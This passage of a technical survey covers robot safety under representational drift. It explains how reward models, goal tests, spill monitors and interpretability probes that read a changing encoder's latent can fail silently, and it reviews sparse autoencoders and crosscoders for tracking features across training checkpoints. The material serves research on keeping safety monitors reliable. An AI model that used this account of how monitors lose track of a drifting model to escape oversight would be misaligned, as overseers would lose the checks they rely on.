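The argument is convincing about values in general but matters less for narrow objectives. Hardly anyone disputes, for example, that coffee should stay in the cup. For that objective, only the last difficulty is serious, and it gets worse when a robot keeps replacing its variables. The impossibility of perfect alignment also does not determine how good an imperfect method can become.

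Their alternative is to ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. It is acceptable only if people have limited it as far as is reasonable, can justify it publicly, including to those who bear it, and can revise the judgement later. The severity of the harm matters as well as its frequency, so a robot that often drips coffee on a tiled floor could be acceptable, while one that very rarely scalds a child could not.

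This approach depends less on the robot's values and more on whether people can anticipate what it will do. van Lier and colleagues compare robots with animals. Animals don't share human values, but people live with them safely because they know roughly what an animal can do, given its body, its past and its surroundings. For a developing robot, the body is a more reliable guide than past behaviour. A gripper too weak to crush a hand stays too weak however the robot comes to represent the hand, but a learner can abandon a working skill after reorganising what it knows, as the children did with the blocks.

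Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues use language models only to supply the robot's missions and drives, and the robot works out for itself how to satisfy them. They reject letting a large pretrained model control the robot directly, because this bypasses the robot's own discovery of goals and skills and because such models are hard to inspect and regulate. In the trial of the complete system, the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. It settled into doing this in three or four steps, close to the practical minimum.

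Drives and missions of this kind are better at steering a robot towards what people want than at keeping it away from what they forbid. In the grid-world scenario, the robot is penalised for disturbing a sleeping person only after it has made the visit. A built-in need could block the first visit, but the designer would then have to define "asleep" in variables that the robot may later discard. Under the staged approach, a robot goes back for further testing when people can no longer anticipate its behaviour, and a rebuilt representation would be a good reason to send it back. A robot that rebuilt its representation every night would never leave testing, so its makers would have to limit the rebuilding or automate the tests.

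## Experiments on rewards and goal tests when the representation drifts

Automated tests can depend on the representation that keeps changing. Suppose an engineer trains a small network to recognise a spill from the kitchen robot's latent, so that nobody has to watch the floor. This network is a *readout*, a component that takes a representation as input. Reward models, goal tests and safety monitors can all be readouts. If the robot keeps learning after the readout is trained, the format of its latent may change, but the readout will still process every latent as if it were in the old format.

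### How a fixed readout goes wrong

Let z be the latent that the encoder computes from a camera image, and let r(z) be the readout's value. After further training, the same image produces a different latent z′, and the readout returns r(z′). This gradual change in how the encoder represents the same input is called *representational drift*. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, as a change in the representation of a task while performance on that task stays the same. An engineer could easily miss such drift, because the robot still carries cups as well as before even though the spill monitor has failed.

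There is a limit on the error if the readout is *L-Lipschitz*, which means that its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves:

|r(z′) − r(z)| ≤ L · ‖z′ − z‖

For example, let r(z) = 3z₁ + 4z₂, for which L = √(3² + 4²) = 5, and let an alarm sound when r is above 0.7. An image of a spill starts at z = (0.2, 0.1) and scores 1. If drift moves it a distance of 0.1, to (0.14, 0.02), the score falls to 0.5 and the alarm does not sound. This drop of 0.5 is the largest the bound allows. Drift of the same distance to (0.28, 0.04) leaves the score at 1.

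A readout with a smaller L tolerates more drift, but it also separates situations less sharply. If spilled and safe latents lie 0.2 apart and their scores have to differ by 1, L must be at least 5. A drift of 0.1 can then move a score halfway from "spilled" to "safe".

### A frozen encoder and an evolving one

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a fixed encoder with a changing one while training a language model to write responses that people prefer. Chu added to the usual reward a second one, which a small network computed from latents of the prompt and the response. Chu froze this network before the main training began. The latents came either from a frozen copy of the original language model or from the model that was still learning.

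Over 1,000 training steps, the extra reward had a variance of 0.002 with the frozen encoder and 0.087 with the evolving one. After training, in a test where another language model picked the better of two responses, the model trained with the frozen encoder won 90.8 per cent of comparisons, the model trained with the evolving encoder won 87.1 per cent, and the model trained without the extra reward won 84.3 per cent. The extra reward therefore still helped when the encoder drifted, but less than half as much.

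The variances are harder to interpret than the win rates. A frozen encoder followed by a fixed network always returns the same value for the same text, so the remaining 0.002 presumably comes from changes in what the model wrote. Some of the 0.087 may have the same cause.

The experiment supports the mechanism, but it can't show how much harm drift would cause in a robot. Chu's main reward didn't depend on the changing latents, and a penalty kept the language model close to its starting point. A developing robot may have neither protection. Chu also cites work in which drift resembled a random walk, and the typical distance grew with the square root of training time. At that rate, a robot that trained four times as long would drift twice as far.

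Freezing may also work less well in a robot. Chu's frozen copy had already learned a great deal about language, but a robot's encoder frozen in its first week might not yet represent how full a cup is. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) warns that even pretrained encoders may barely register small visual differences that matter to a task, which can make a reward based on their latents misleading.

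### How learning rules affect drift

Instead of freezing the encoder, engineers can let it learn in a way that protects what it learned before. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image-recognition networks on 20 tasks in a row, each with five categories. After every task, they showed the network the same images from the first task and recorded its internal activity. They compared ordinary training, which quickly lost the old tasks, with three protective methods:

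- *Replay* mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data.
- *Distillation* copies the network before each new task and trains the updated network to reproduce the copy's outputs for the old categories.
- *Weight anchoring* estimates how much each connection mattered to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones.

Replay preserved the old skills best, but the network's activity for the same images drifted further with each new task. Weight anchoring, at the strong setting Si and Qin used, kept that activity almost unchanged, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Distillation produced more drift than weight anchoring and less than replay.

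They also used replay to train a different kind of network on a sequence of 18 short tasks involving decisions and memory. Its accuracy stayed at 95 per cent or higher on nearly every old task, but the correlation between its activity on the same trials at the beginning and end of the sequence fell to 0.59.

These networks kept their scores because replay also trained their output layers, which could adjust as the representation drifted. A separate monitor that was fitted after the first task and never updated could not have adjusted in this way.

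Si and Qin then tested how stability affects new learning by adding a penalty to replay for changes in the first task's activity. Stronger penalties reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but they lowered accuracy on new tasks. This is likely because the same units have to serve old and new tasks, and requiring them to respond to every old image exactly as before rules out many solutions to the new task. Si and Qin caution that the penalty might hinder learning for other reasons, and that a better method might suppress drift with less loss of accuracy on new tasks.

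The relations between images were much more stable than the activity for any one image, and images of the same category still formed clusters. An engineer could therefore keep labelled pictures of spills and clean floors, run them through the current encoder, and check which group a new image is closest to. This method doesn't need fixed coordinates, as long as the clusters remain.

### A reward predictor that keeps up

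*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports a test closer to the case of a developing robot than those experiments, whose networks didn't act. An agent learned a series of tasks using a world model, one part of which predicted reward from the latent. The researchers expected this part to forget earlier tasks, so they measured how much higher its predictions were at real successes than at moments without reward. They then divided this gap at the end of all training by the gap just after the agent had learned the task.

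For a task that the agent always forgot how to perform, the three runs gave ratios of 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01. The reward predictor had kept training on replayed experience and tracked the drift in the latent space, while frozen predictors got worse. The agent's policy had also kept training but still got worse, so the system could recognise success at a task it could no longer perform.

Without replay, new learning completely overwrote the old representation. Replay therefore looks like a good way to preserve a learned reward, but the agent has to keep old experiences and the rewards it received for them.

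Some systems avoid storing old images by generating them. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2018), in *Continual State Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning using Generative Replay*, trained an encoder in one simulated room and then in another where the food had a different colour. Before the second round, the old model generated images of the first room to mix with the new ones. The updated encoder could still reconstruct both rooms, and its error on the first room was about a quarter of the error after ordinary retraining. But the researchers trained new policies on the updated latents, so the experiment doesn't show whether an old readout would still have worked, since an encoder can retain everything about a room but store it in a different format.

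### Lost features and misread features

If a readout fails after drift, an engineer can fit a new one, but this helps only if the latent still contains the necessary information. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, separate these two kinds of failure in what they call the *feature-reader model*. They treat each *feature*, a recognisable property of the input, as a direction in the network's activity:

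a = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …

Here a is the activity, fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present in the input, and the vector φᵢ gives that feature's direction and strength in the representation. A readout w returns w · a. Learning a new task changes both the feature vectors and the readout.

Suppose the vector for "coffee on the floor" and the readout are both (1, 0). The readout then returns how strongly the feature is present. If training rotates the vector to (0, 1), the old readout returns 0 however much coffee is on the floor. Masip and colleagues call this *readout misalignment*. Changing the readout to (0, 1) fully restores the original output.

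The other failure is a loss of *allocated capacity*, which measures how far a feature has a direction to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

Two features of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If "dark tile" rotates to 60 degrees from "coffee on the floor", the capacity of each falls to 0.8, and a readout pointed at one also responds to the other. If the coffee feature then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. With two features in two dimensions, an engineer could still choose a readout that cancels the overlap. But networks often store more features than they have dimensions, which makes some interference unavoidable.

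The model also predicts which features are likely to be damaged. Training on the new task does not push a feature to change if it never appears there, although weight decay, a common training setting, can make it fade. The worst damage occurs when a feature appears in both tasks but points to opposite answers. If a feature is present but irrelevant to the new task, training does not favor preserving it. The coffee level in a cup would be such a feature while the robot learns only to deliver cups, because the robot sees the coffee every day but gets no reward for noticing how full the cup is.

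Masip and colleagues looked for these failures in an image-recognition network that learned five tasks in turn. They used crosscoders to follow its features from one task to the next and built new readouts from the features' changed directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped with the others, so they concluded that fading had caused most of the lost accuracy. The evidence is preliminary because the network was small and the crosscoders identified its features only approximately, so readouts retrained on labelled images might have recovered more.

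Refitting has also helped only partly in experiments on language models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed probes, small classifiers that read a chosen property from a model's internal activity, while the model trained on coding tasks. The score of a probe fixed at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint limited the fall to 0.792, avoiding about half of the loss. The remaining loss could reflect lost information, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

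Drift can also be much faster. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the new activity back towards its old position undid about half of the drift, and a full repair required a more complicated correction. Anyone who uses probes to monitor a model during training would therefore have to recalibrate them regularly.

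### An archive of behaviours in a changing space

In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) built an agent that combines several of these remedies. It learns a series of grid-world tasks, such as fetching objects and unlocking doors, and later returns to them. For each task, it keeps an archive of up to 384 policies that work in different ways. A network called the *embedder* turns recordings of each policy into a point in a latent space. When a new task arrives, the agent picks policies that lie far apart in this space, tries each briefly, and continues training from the most promising.

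If the embedder changes, points computed before and after the change are no longer comparable, even though the stored policies are the same. So after each task, Lillo and Cheney freeze a copy of the embedder and train the live version on a mixture of old and new recordings. A penalty keeps certain *anchor* recordings close to where the frozen copy places them. Finally, the agent runs the recordings of every archived policy through the updated embedder and replaces all the old points.

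Over 20 runs, the agent had an average success rate of 0.706, compared with 0.507 for a version that kept the embedder fixed and never recomputed the points. This seems to contradict Chu's result, in which the frozen encoder did better. The results probably differ because Chu's encoder had learned from a large body of text before it was frozen, while the fixed embedder had to describe behaviour in tasks it had never seen.

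The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of continued learning from that of recomputing the points. The full system also took 1.3 times as long as continuing to train one policy, and its memory use peaked at about 53 gigabytes.

Drift could lead this agent to try the wrong policies, but it couldn't change what counted as success, because the grid world determined that.

### Goals measured by latent distance

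The risk is greater when distance in the latent space is itself the reward. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, let a person give a robot arm its goal as a picture of the desired result. If e is the encoder, s the current image and g the goal image, the reward is

r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

Suppose the encoder places the goal at (2, 0) and the current scene at (2, 1), so the reward is −1. Retraining then rotates the latent space by 90 degrees, which moves the goal to (0, 2) and the scene to (−1, 2). If the robot encodes both images again, the reward is still −1. If it keeps the goal's old latent, a scene that matches the goal image perfectly earns about −2.8, and the robot can earn more by producing some other scene that the new encoder places at (2, 0).

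Nair and colleagues' robot stores its experience as raw images. Whenever it reuses an experience for training, it encodes the images with the current encoder and recomputes the reward. But the algorithm stores the goals the robot invents for practice as latents, and some of these go out of date as the encoder changes. This matters less because the robot often replaces them with new ones, and people always give it goals as images. On a real arm, the method pushed a puck to an average of 4.5 centimetres from its target, compared with 14.9 centimetres for a method that worked directly on pixels.

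*Skew-Fit* (2019), which extends the method, retrains the encoder frequently, every 500 steps early in one schedule. Agents that choose their own goals face the same problem with their records of what they have achieved. In *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019), Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer had a program search for new patterns in a continuous version of the Game of Life. The program re-encoded every earlier result after each round of encoder training. They argue that a fixed, pretrained goal space would have made it harder to find patterns unlike those in the training set. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) uses the same kind of update for an archive of behaviours.

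A person can also give the goal in words and leave another model to find a suitable image. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) starts from an instruction such as "open the drawer". A vision-language model compares pairs of camera images and chooses the one closer to fulfilling the instruction. The comparisons give each image a rating, like a chess player's, so one mistake does little harm. The agent's reward depends on its distance from the top-rated image in the encoder's latent space. The encoder trains at every step, and the agent recomputes all its stored rewards every 5,000 steps. The agent reached an average success rate of about 95 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the best competing method. This result shows that an agent can learn well while its encoder changes, but not how much the recomputation contributed.

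Recomputing rewards makes the old and new ones consistent, but they can still be wrong. *GORDON* (2026), which uses latent distance to reward robot manipulation, points out that several states may be close to the goal in latent space and still fail the task. If retraining moves the representation of a nearly full cup with a small spill closer to that of the goal image, recomputing will raise the reward for every similar spill in the robot's memory.

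Policies may depend less on latent distances than rewards do. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), agents in a large maze scored 31.9 when each goal had a random code and 30.0 when the codes contained the exact distances. The agents with random codes seem to have used them mainly to identify the goal. Such a policy could work with an arbitrary code, but it would still have to relearn the codes if they changed.

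### Choosing a remedy

The four main remedies fail under different conditions.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder that the readout uses | The readout can't benefit from new distinctions | The encoder already represents everything the objective depends on |
| Anchor chosen representations | The agent may learn new tasks less well | The anchored examples cover the cases that matter |
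| Refit the readout | Engineers need labelled recordings and must repeat the work after each change | The new latent still contains the information |
| Re-label from outside | Someone must pay for the judgements and recompute stored rewards | The outside judge is reliable and can see what matters |

As in Chu's experiment, an engineer can freeze a separate copy of the encoder for the readout and let the agent's own encoder keep developing. This works well for a monitor that checks real camera images. It works less well for judging plans, because the robot's world model predicts future latents in the updated encoder's format, which the old readout can't interpret. The engineer would have to turn those predictions back into images, and any error in the images could mislead the monitor.

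Refitting is more practical for a robot that plans in its latent space. The engineer can refit the spill readout to some of the labelled recordings and, as with regression probes, test it on the rest before the robot goes back to work.

Outside judgements are most useful for situations that the recordings don't cover. If the camera shows a new kind of spill, a person or a vision-language model can label it. The engineer can then add the labelled image to the recordings, so later refits won't need another judgement of the same case.

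If the refitted readout still misses spills that the previous version caught, the new latent may have lost the information needed to detect them. The engineer should therefore save the old encoder before each rebuild, so that the robot can return to it or the spill monitor can keep using it.

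## Following internal features from one training checkpoint to the next

An engineer who saves the robot's encoder before each rebuild collects a series of *checkpoints*, copies of one network saved at different points in its training. If the spill monitor stops working, these copies could show whether the network's own feature for a spill has rotated, split into narrower features or vanished. To find out, the engineer has to decide which feature in the later copy, if any, is the same as the one in the earlier copy.

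Comparing checkpoints unit by unit doesn't work well, because the networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that in a robot's control network, one quantity, such as the gripper's movement, is spread over several coordinates, and each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities. The engineer has to separate these quantities before comparing checkpoints.

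### Separating activity into features

A *sparse autoencoder* does this by rewriting a network's activity as a few active features out of many. Let h be the activity of one layer for one input. The autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoding. It gives each feature a score, and the function σ sets most scores to zero, so z lists how active each feature is. The second line rebuilds h by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its activity. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

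L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activity. The second, weighted by α, is the sparsity loss, often the sum of the activities in z.

For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0) for "cup", (0, 1) for "spill" and (0.6, 0.8) for "oven on". If the layer's activity is (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from 1.2 of "cup" and 1.6 of "spill", or from 2 of "oven on". With α = 0.1, the sparsity loss is 0.28 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the single feature. TopK autoencoders drop the sparsity loss and keep only the k largest feature activities.

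### Matching features by when they are active

The simplest way to compare checkpoints is to train a separate autoencoder on each and match the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features have life history. And we should care*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. For a model with 160 million parameters and one with 410 million, they trained an autoencoder on each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000.

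They then ran the same text through all the checkpoints and recorded each feature's activity at 20,000 positions. The similarity of feature u at one checkpoint and feature v at the next is the correlation of their activities a_u and a_v over the positions s:

r(u, v) = Σₛ (a_u(s) − ā_u)(a_v(s) − ā_v) / (‖a_u − ā_u‖ · ‖a_v − ā_v‖)

where ā is a feature's average activity. An algorithm pairs the features one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and a pair counts as a match only if r is at least 0.5. A feature is *alive* if it is active at 0.5 per cent or more of the positions. A living feature with no partner at the previous checkpoint has been *born*, and one with no partner at the next has *died*. A chain of matches forms a lineage, and a feature *survives* if its lineage reaches the last checkpoint.

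Most of the turnover came early, with the number of births per step falling about fortyfold in the first 1 per cent of training. In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the features with the most widely spread activity at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of those with the narrowest. Stecher and colleagues also found 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger that stayed stable through at least four of the six later checkpoints. They call these *persistent carriers*.

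Removing all the carriers at once raised the smaller model's prediction loss by 0.90 nats, which means that the probability of the correct next word fell, on a geometric average, to about 41 per cent of what it had been. Removing a similar number of broad but less persistent features raised the loss by 0.57 nats, and removing narrow ones did not raise it. The uncertainty ranges for 0.90 and 0.57 overlap, but the gap was clearer in the larger model, where the loss rose by 0.52 nats without the carriers and by 0.14 without the broad but less persistent features.

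However, long-lived features weren't always important. Nineteen of the 51 carriers responded mainly to things like encoding errors and fragments of characters, and a language model could label them only with low confidence. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, barely raised it.

Survival in this sense is also weak evidence that an old readout still works. At step 1,000 the carriers were active in much the same places as at the end of training, but their directions were close to random compared with the final ones. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions back into the final autoencoders, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the carriers. A spill monitor that relied on a feature's old direction could therefore fail even though the feature had survived.

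In the last layer of the smaller model, the number of live features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's predictions kept improving. Behavioural tests alone would have missed this change. But the autoencoder had also stopped describing that layer accurately, and putting its reconstruction into the model did more harm than replacing the layer's activity with an average. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the autoencoder's failure rather than a change in the model.

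### One set of features for all checkpoints

A *crosscoder* avoids matching by learning a single set of features for several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, ran each piece of text through every checkpoint c, which gives one activity x_c per checkpoint. The crosscoder combines them:

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

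ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each feature i has one activity fᵢ for all the checkpoints but a separate direction dᵢ,c at each. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty with weight λ:

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ,c‖

If a feature is no use at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero. The length of the direction therefore serves as a measure of the feature's strength. For two checkpoints, the *relative decoder norm* is

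‖dᵢ,late‖ / (‖dᵢ,early‖ + ‖dᵢ,late‖)

A feature with a value near 0 belongs to the earlier checkpoint, one near 1 belongs to the later checkpoint, and one near 0.5 belongs to both. Masip and colleagues used this design in their study of forgetting.

Bayazit and colleagues studied how three language models with about a billion parameters learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. The accuracy of one of them, Pythia, rose from near chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training. The features that mattered early responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans". Later ones responded to whole classes, such as prepositions or plural nouns for people, and new features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages gave way to shared ones.

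To test a feature's causal importance, they estimated how far removing it would shift the model's preference from the correct verb to the wrong one. They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints. A feature for the noun "woman" scored 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it lost most of its importance and then regained some. A preposition feature scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same checkpoints.

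Bayazit and colleagues used gradients to approximate the effects of removing features, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a causal relationship. Their ratio also omits the sign of the effect. If a feature supported the right verb at one checkpoint and the wrong verb just as strongly at another, it would score 0.5 at both and look unchanged. An engineer would want to know about that reversal if the feature were tied to an objective.

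With more checkpoints, a crosscoder can also show when a change happened. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 checkpoints of Pythia and found that most features began to form around step 1,000. The features' directions before that point were nearly at right angles to their directions after it, and they changed more slowly from then on.

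*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to weights. A language model ends with a readout, an output matrix that has one row per token and turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. The study fitted one set of features to all the matrix's rows at 32 checkpoints. In three Pythia models, the matrix reorganised most strongly between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training. A fourth model, OLMo-2-7B, changed most at a similar stage, but its peak did not stand out statistically.

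They then tested which features determined the choice between "is" and "are". They took hidden states from step 1,000, read them with a reconstruction of the final matrix, and chose eight features using half of the test sentences. On the other half, removing those eight features lowered accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487, about chance. When they instead removed random features of similar size and frequency, accuracy was 0.931. This is stronger evidence than a gradient estimate because they removed the features and had a matched comparison, but it concerns a reconstructed matrix, not the one the model was using at that step.

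He and colleagues also found that information can be present before the model uses it. In the largest Pythia model at step 512, a probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly from the hidden state, but the model's choice of verb was still no better than chance. Similarly, a robot that fails a spill test might already represent the spill.

### A case with three features

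The two methods can disagree. Suppose an engineer runs ten kitchen images through an earlier and a later checkpoint, and each feature is on (1) or off (0) for each image.

| Checkpoint | Feature | Images in which it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Cup in view | 1, 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| Earlier | Liquid on the floor | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Earlier | Oven on | 8, 9 |
| Later | Cup in view | 1, 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| Later | Coffee on the floor | 1, 2, 3 |
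| Later | Water on the floor | 4 |

The cup feature has persisted, the liquid feature has split in two, and the oven feature has disappeared.

Matching by activity gives the cup feature a correlation of 1. "Liquid" and "coffee" are on together in 0.3 of the images, and their separate shares are 0.4 and 0.3, so

r = (0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.80

The same calculation for "liquid" and "water" gives 0.41. The method therefore pairs "liquid" with "coffee" and classifies "liquid" as having survived, "water" as born and "oven on" as having died. An engineer who moved the spill monitor to the "coffee" feature would miss every puddle of water.

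If the liquid feature had instead split into four, each active in only one image, all four correlations would be 0.41. The method would then count this as a death, although the network could still recognise every spill.

A crosscoder could use one feature for "liquid" at the earlier checkpoint and two more for "coffee" and "water" at the later one. It could also use only the "coffee" and "water" features and give both the old "liquid" direction at the earlier checkpoint. If every direction has length 1, both options give perfect reconstruction and a penalty of 2λ for a spill image, but the second needs two features instead of three, which leaves one free to represent something else.

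| What happened | Matching by activity | Crosscoder with the shorter description |
|---|---|---|
| Cup persisted | Survived | Present at both checkpoints |
| Liquid split into coffee and water | Survived as coffee; water born | Coffee and water both present at both checkpoints |
| Oven disappeared | Died | Present only at the earlier checkpoint |

The crosscoder wrongly attributes a distinction between coffee and water to the earlier network. Each feature's activity is computed from all the checkpoints together, so the distinction can come from the later network. The features' directions reveal the error, since "coffee" and "water" point exactly the same way at the earlier checkpoint. A probe trained on the earlier network alone would also fail to tell them apart, provided that the earlier network really hadn't represented the difference.

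### Different seeds, different features

Features can seem to appear or disappear even when the network hasn't changed. An autoencoder starts training from random weights, set by a number called a seed, and different seeds lead to partly different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly all of them, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

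With settings like these, about a quarter of features would have no match even if an engineer compared a checkpoint with itself. As a control, the engineer can train two autoencoders with different seeds on each checkpoint and measure the mismatch between them. If 40 per cent of features have no match across two checkpoints and 25 per cent have none within one, only the 15-point difference suggests a change in the network. The autoencoders should also have the same amount of training, because *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that the match rate between seeds depends on it.

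Stecher and colleagues repeated their study with other initialisations, and the number of carriers varied by no more than 12 per cent. This suggests that the number is stable, but it doesn't show that the carriers are the same features in each run.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial defence of the method. They found that removing unstable features did less damage to the model than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Although individual unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of the network's activity. An engineer can therefore compare whole regions, or pool several runs and keep the features that recur. But the unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Spills are rare too, so a small average effect does not show that a feature is unimportant when one occurs.

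A stricter test is whether matched features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends comparing how the network's output changes when each feature is removed, and reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have similar directions. In an image model, the share of pairs that passed was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

### Very large activations

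*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in several language models, the most important features were harder to find again than randomly chosen ones. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

They traced this to a few extremely large values in the middle layers, which put between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variation in activity along one direction. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild the component along that direction from many combinations of features. For instance, it can produce (10, 0) from a single feature, or as 5 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1), where the sideways parts cancel. Training with different seeds produces different combinations. Removing one feature of such a pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, and the resulting error makes the removed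 feature look important.

The fix is to subtract the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features then recurred. Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders on two checkpoints of a larger Pythia model, one from step 71,000 and one from the end of training. There, the fix raised the share of top features that recurred across seeds from 2.7 to 93 per cent. The share for all features stayed between 66 and 70 per cent, so the fix makes the ranking reliable but does not remove the general dependence on seeds.

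This may be relevant to the persistent carriers. Stecher and colleagues also used TopK autoencoders on Pythia, ranked groups of features by the damage from removing them, and found that removing features with no clear meaning caused most of the damage. Features that together reconstruct one huge component would tend to be active on the same tokens, so they could match by activity from one checkpoint to the next. Repeating the removals after subtracting the dominant direction would show how much of the 0.90 nats remains.

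### Continuity that the method creates

A crosscoder has to reconstruct the activations of every checkpoint at once, so training favours features that help with all of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two networks. Crosscoders consistently learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their remedy reserves some features for each network and fixes those features' directions in the other network at zero. It found more of the exclusive concepts but usually raised more false alarms. That tradeoff is reasonable for a safety check, because an engineer can investigate a false alarm.

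*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two language models of different designs using a crosscoder, which classed thousands of features as shared. Many of these features had unrelated directions in the two models, and some had opposite ones. Such low similarity is a reason to check a feature's effects, but it doesn't prove that the match is false, because two separately trained networks can store the same property in different directions. Ge and colleagues found that even within a single network, most directions turned by about 90 degrees early in training.

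Ge and colleagues answer the general worry by appealing to the loss. Unrelated features are active on different inputs, so merging them would add reconstruction errors, and splitting a shared feature in two would waste space. They found that their features had consistent meanings and were rarely split. The argument is convincing for unrelated features, but it doesn't cover the coffee and water case, where the false history adds no error and saves space.

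The penalty can also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a feature's activity is 1 and its true direction at the earlier checkpoint has length n. Training the crosscoder minimises (n − d)² + λd, where d is the length of the learned direction. This gives d = n − λ/2, or zero if n is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a weak feature of length 0.04 gets a learned length of zero, so it wrongly appears to be absent from the earlier checkpoint. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this *complete shrinkage* and recommends BatchTopK, which limits how many features are active without penalising the length of their directions.

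The number of features that seem to disappear can therefore depend heavily on the crosscoder's settings. Delisle and Tan's crosscoder assigned 13.4 per cent of its features to the earlier Pythia checkpoint alone with a weak penalty, 0.1 per cent with a penalty ten times stronger, and none with a TopK rule.

The choice of checkpoints also affects how features are classified. He et al. classed 24 per cent of the features in one Pythia model's output matrix as appearing early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02 per cent.

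One control is to run the same method where little or no difference should appear. When Delisle and Tan gave a crosscoder two identical copies of one network's activity, it found no features exclusive to either copy. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, trains a second "null" crosscoder with the same data and settings. It accepts the real crosscoder only if it has at least twice as many features specific to one period or language as the null one.

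### From text to a changing robot

Most of this evidence comes from language models, and the rest mainly from image models. Researchers have begun to use sparse autoencoders on robots' control networks. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, sorts a network's features by whether they are more strongly associated with successful attempts or with a particular kind of failure. But it studies a network that is already trained, and doesn't follow the features as a robot develops.

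Both ways of linking checkpoints by their activity need the same inputs at each checkpoint. That is easy with text, because anyone can run an old sentence through a new model. But if a robot gets a new camera, its new encoder may not accept the old images, or the images may be too different from those it was trained on. Engineers could pair images taken by the two cameras at the same moment, but only if they mount both for a while and record from both. A crosscoder can handle such pairs, since Jiralerspong and Bricken compared language models that divide text into tokens differently by aligning the corresponding passages.

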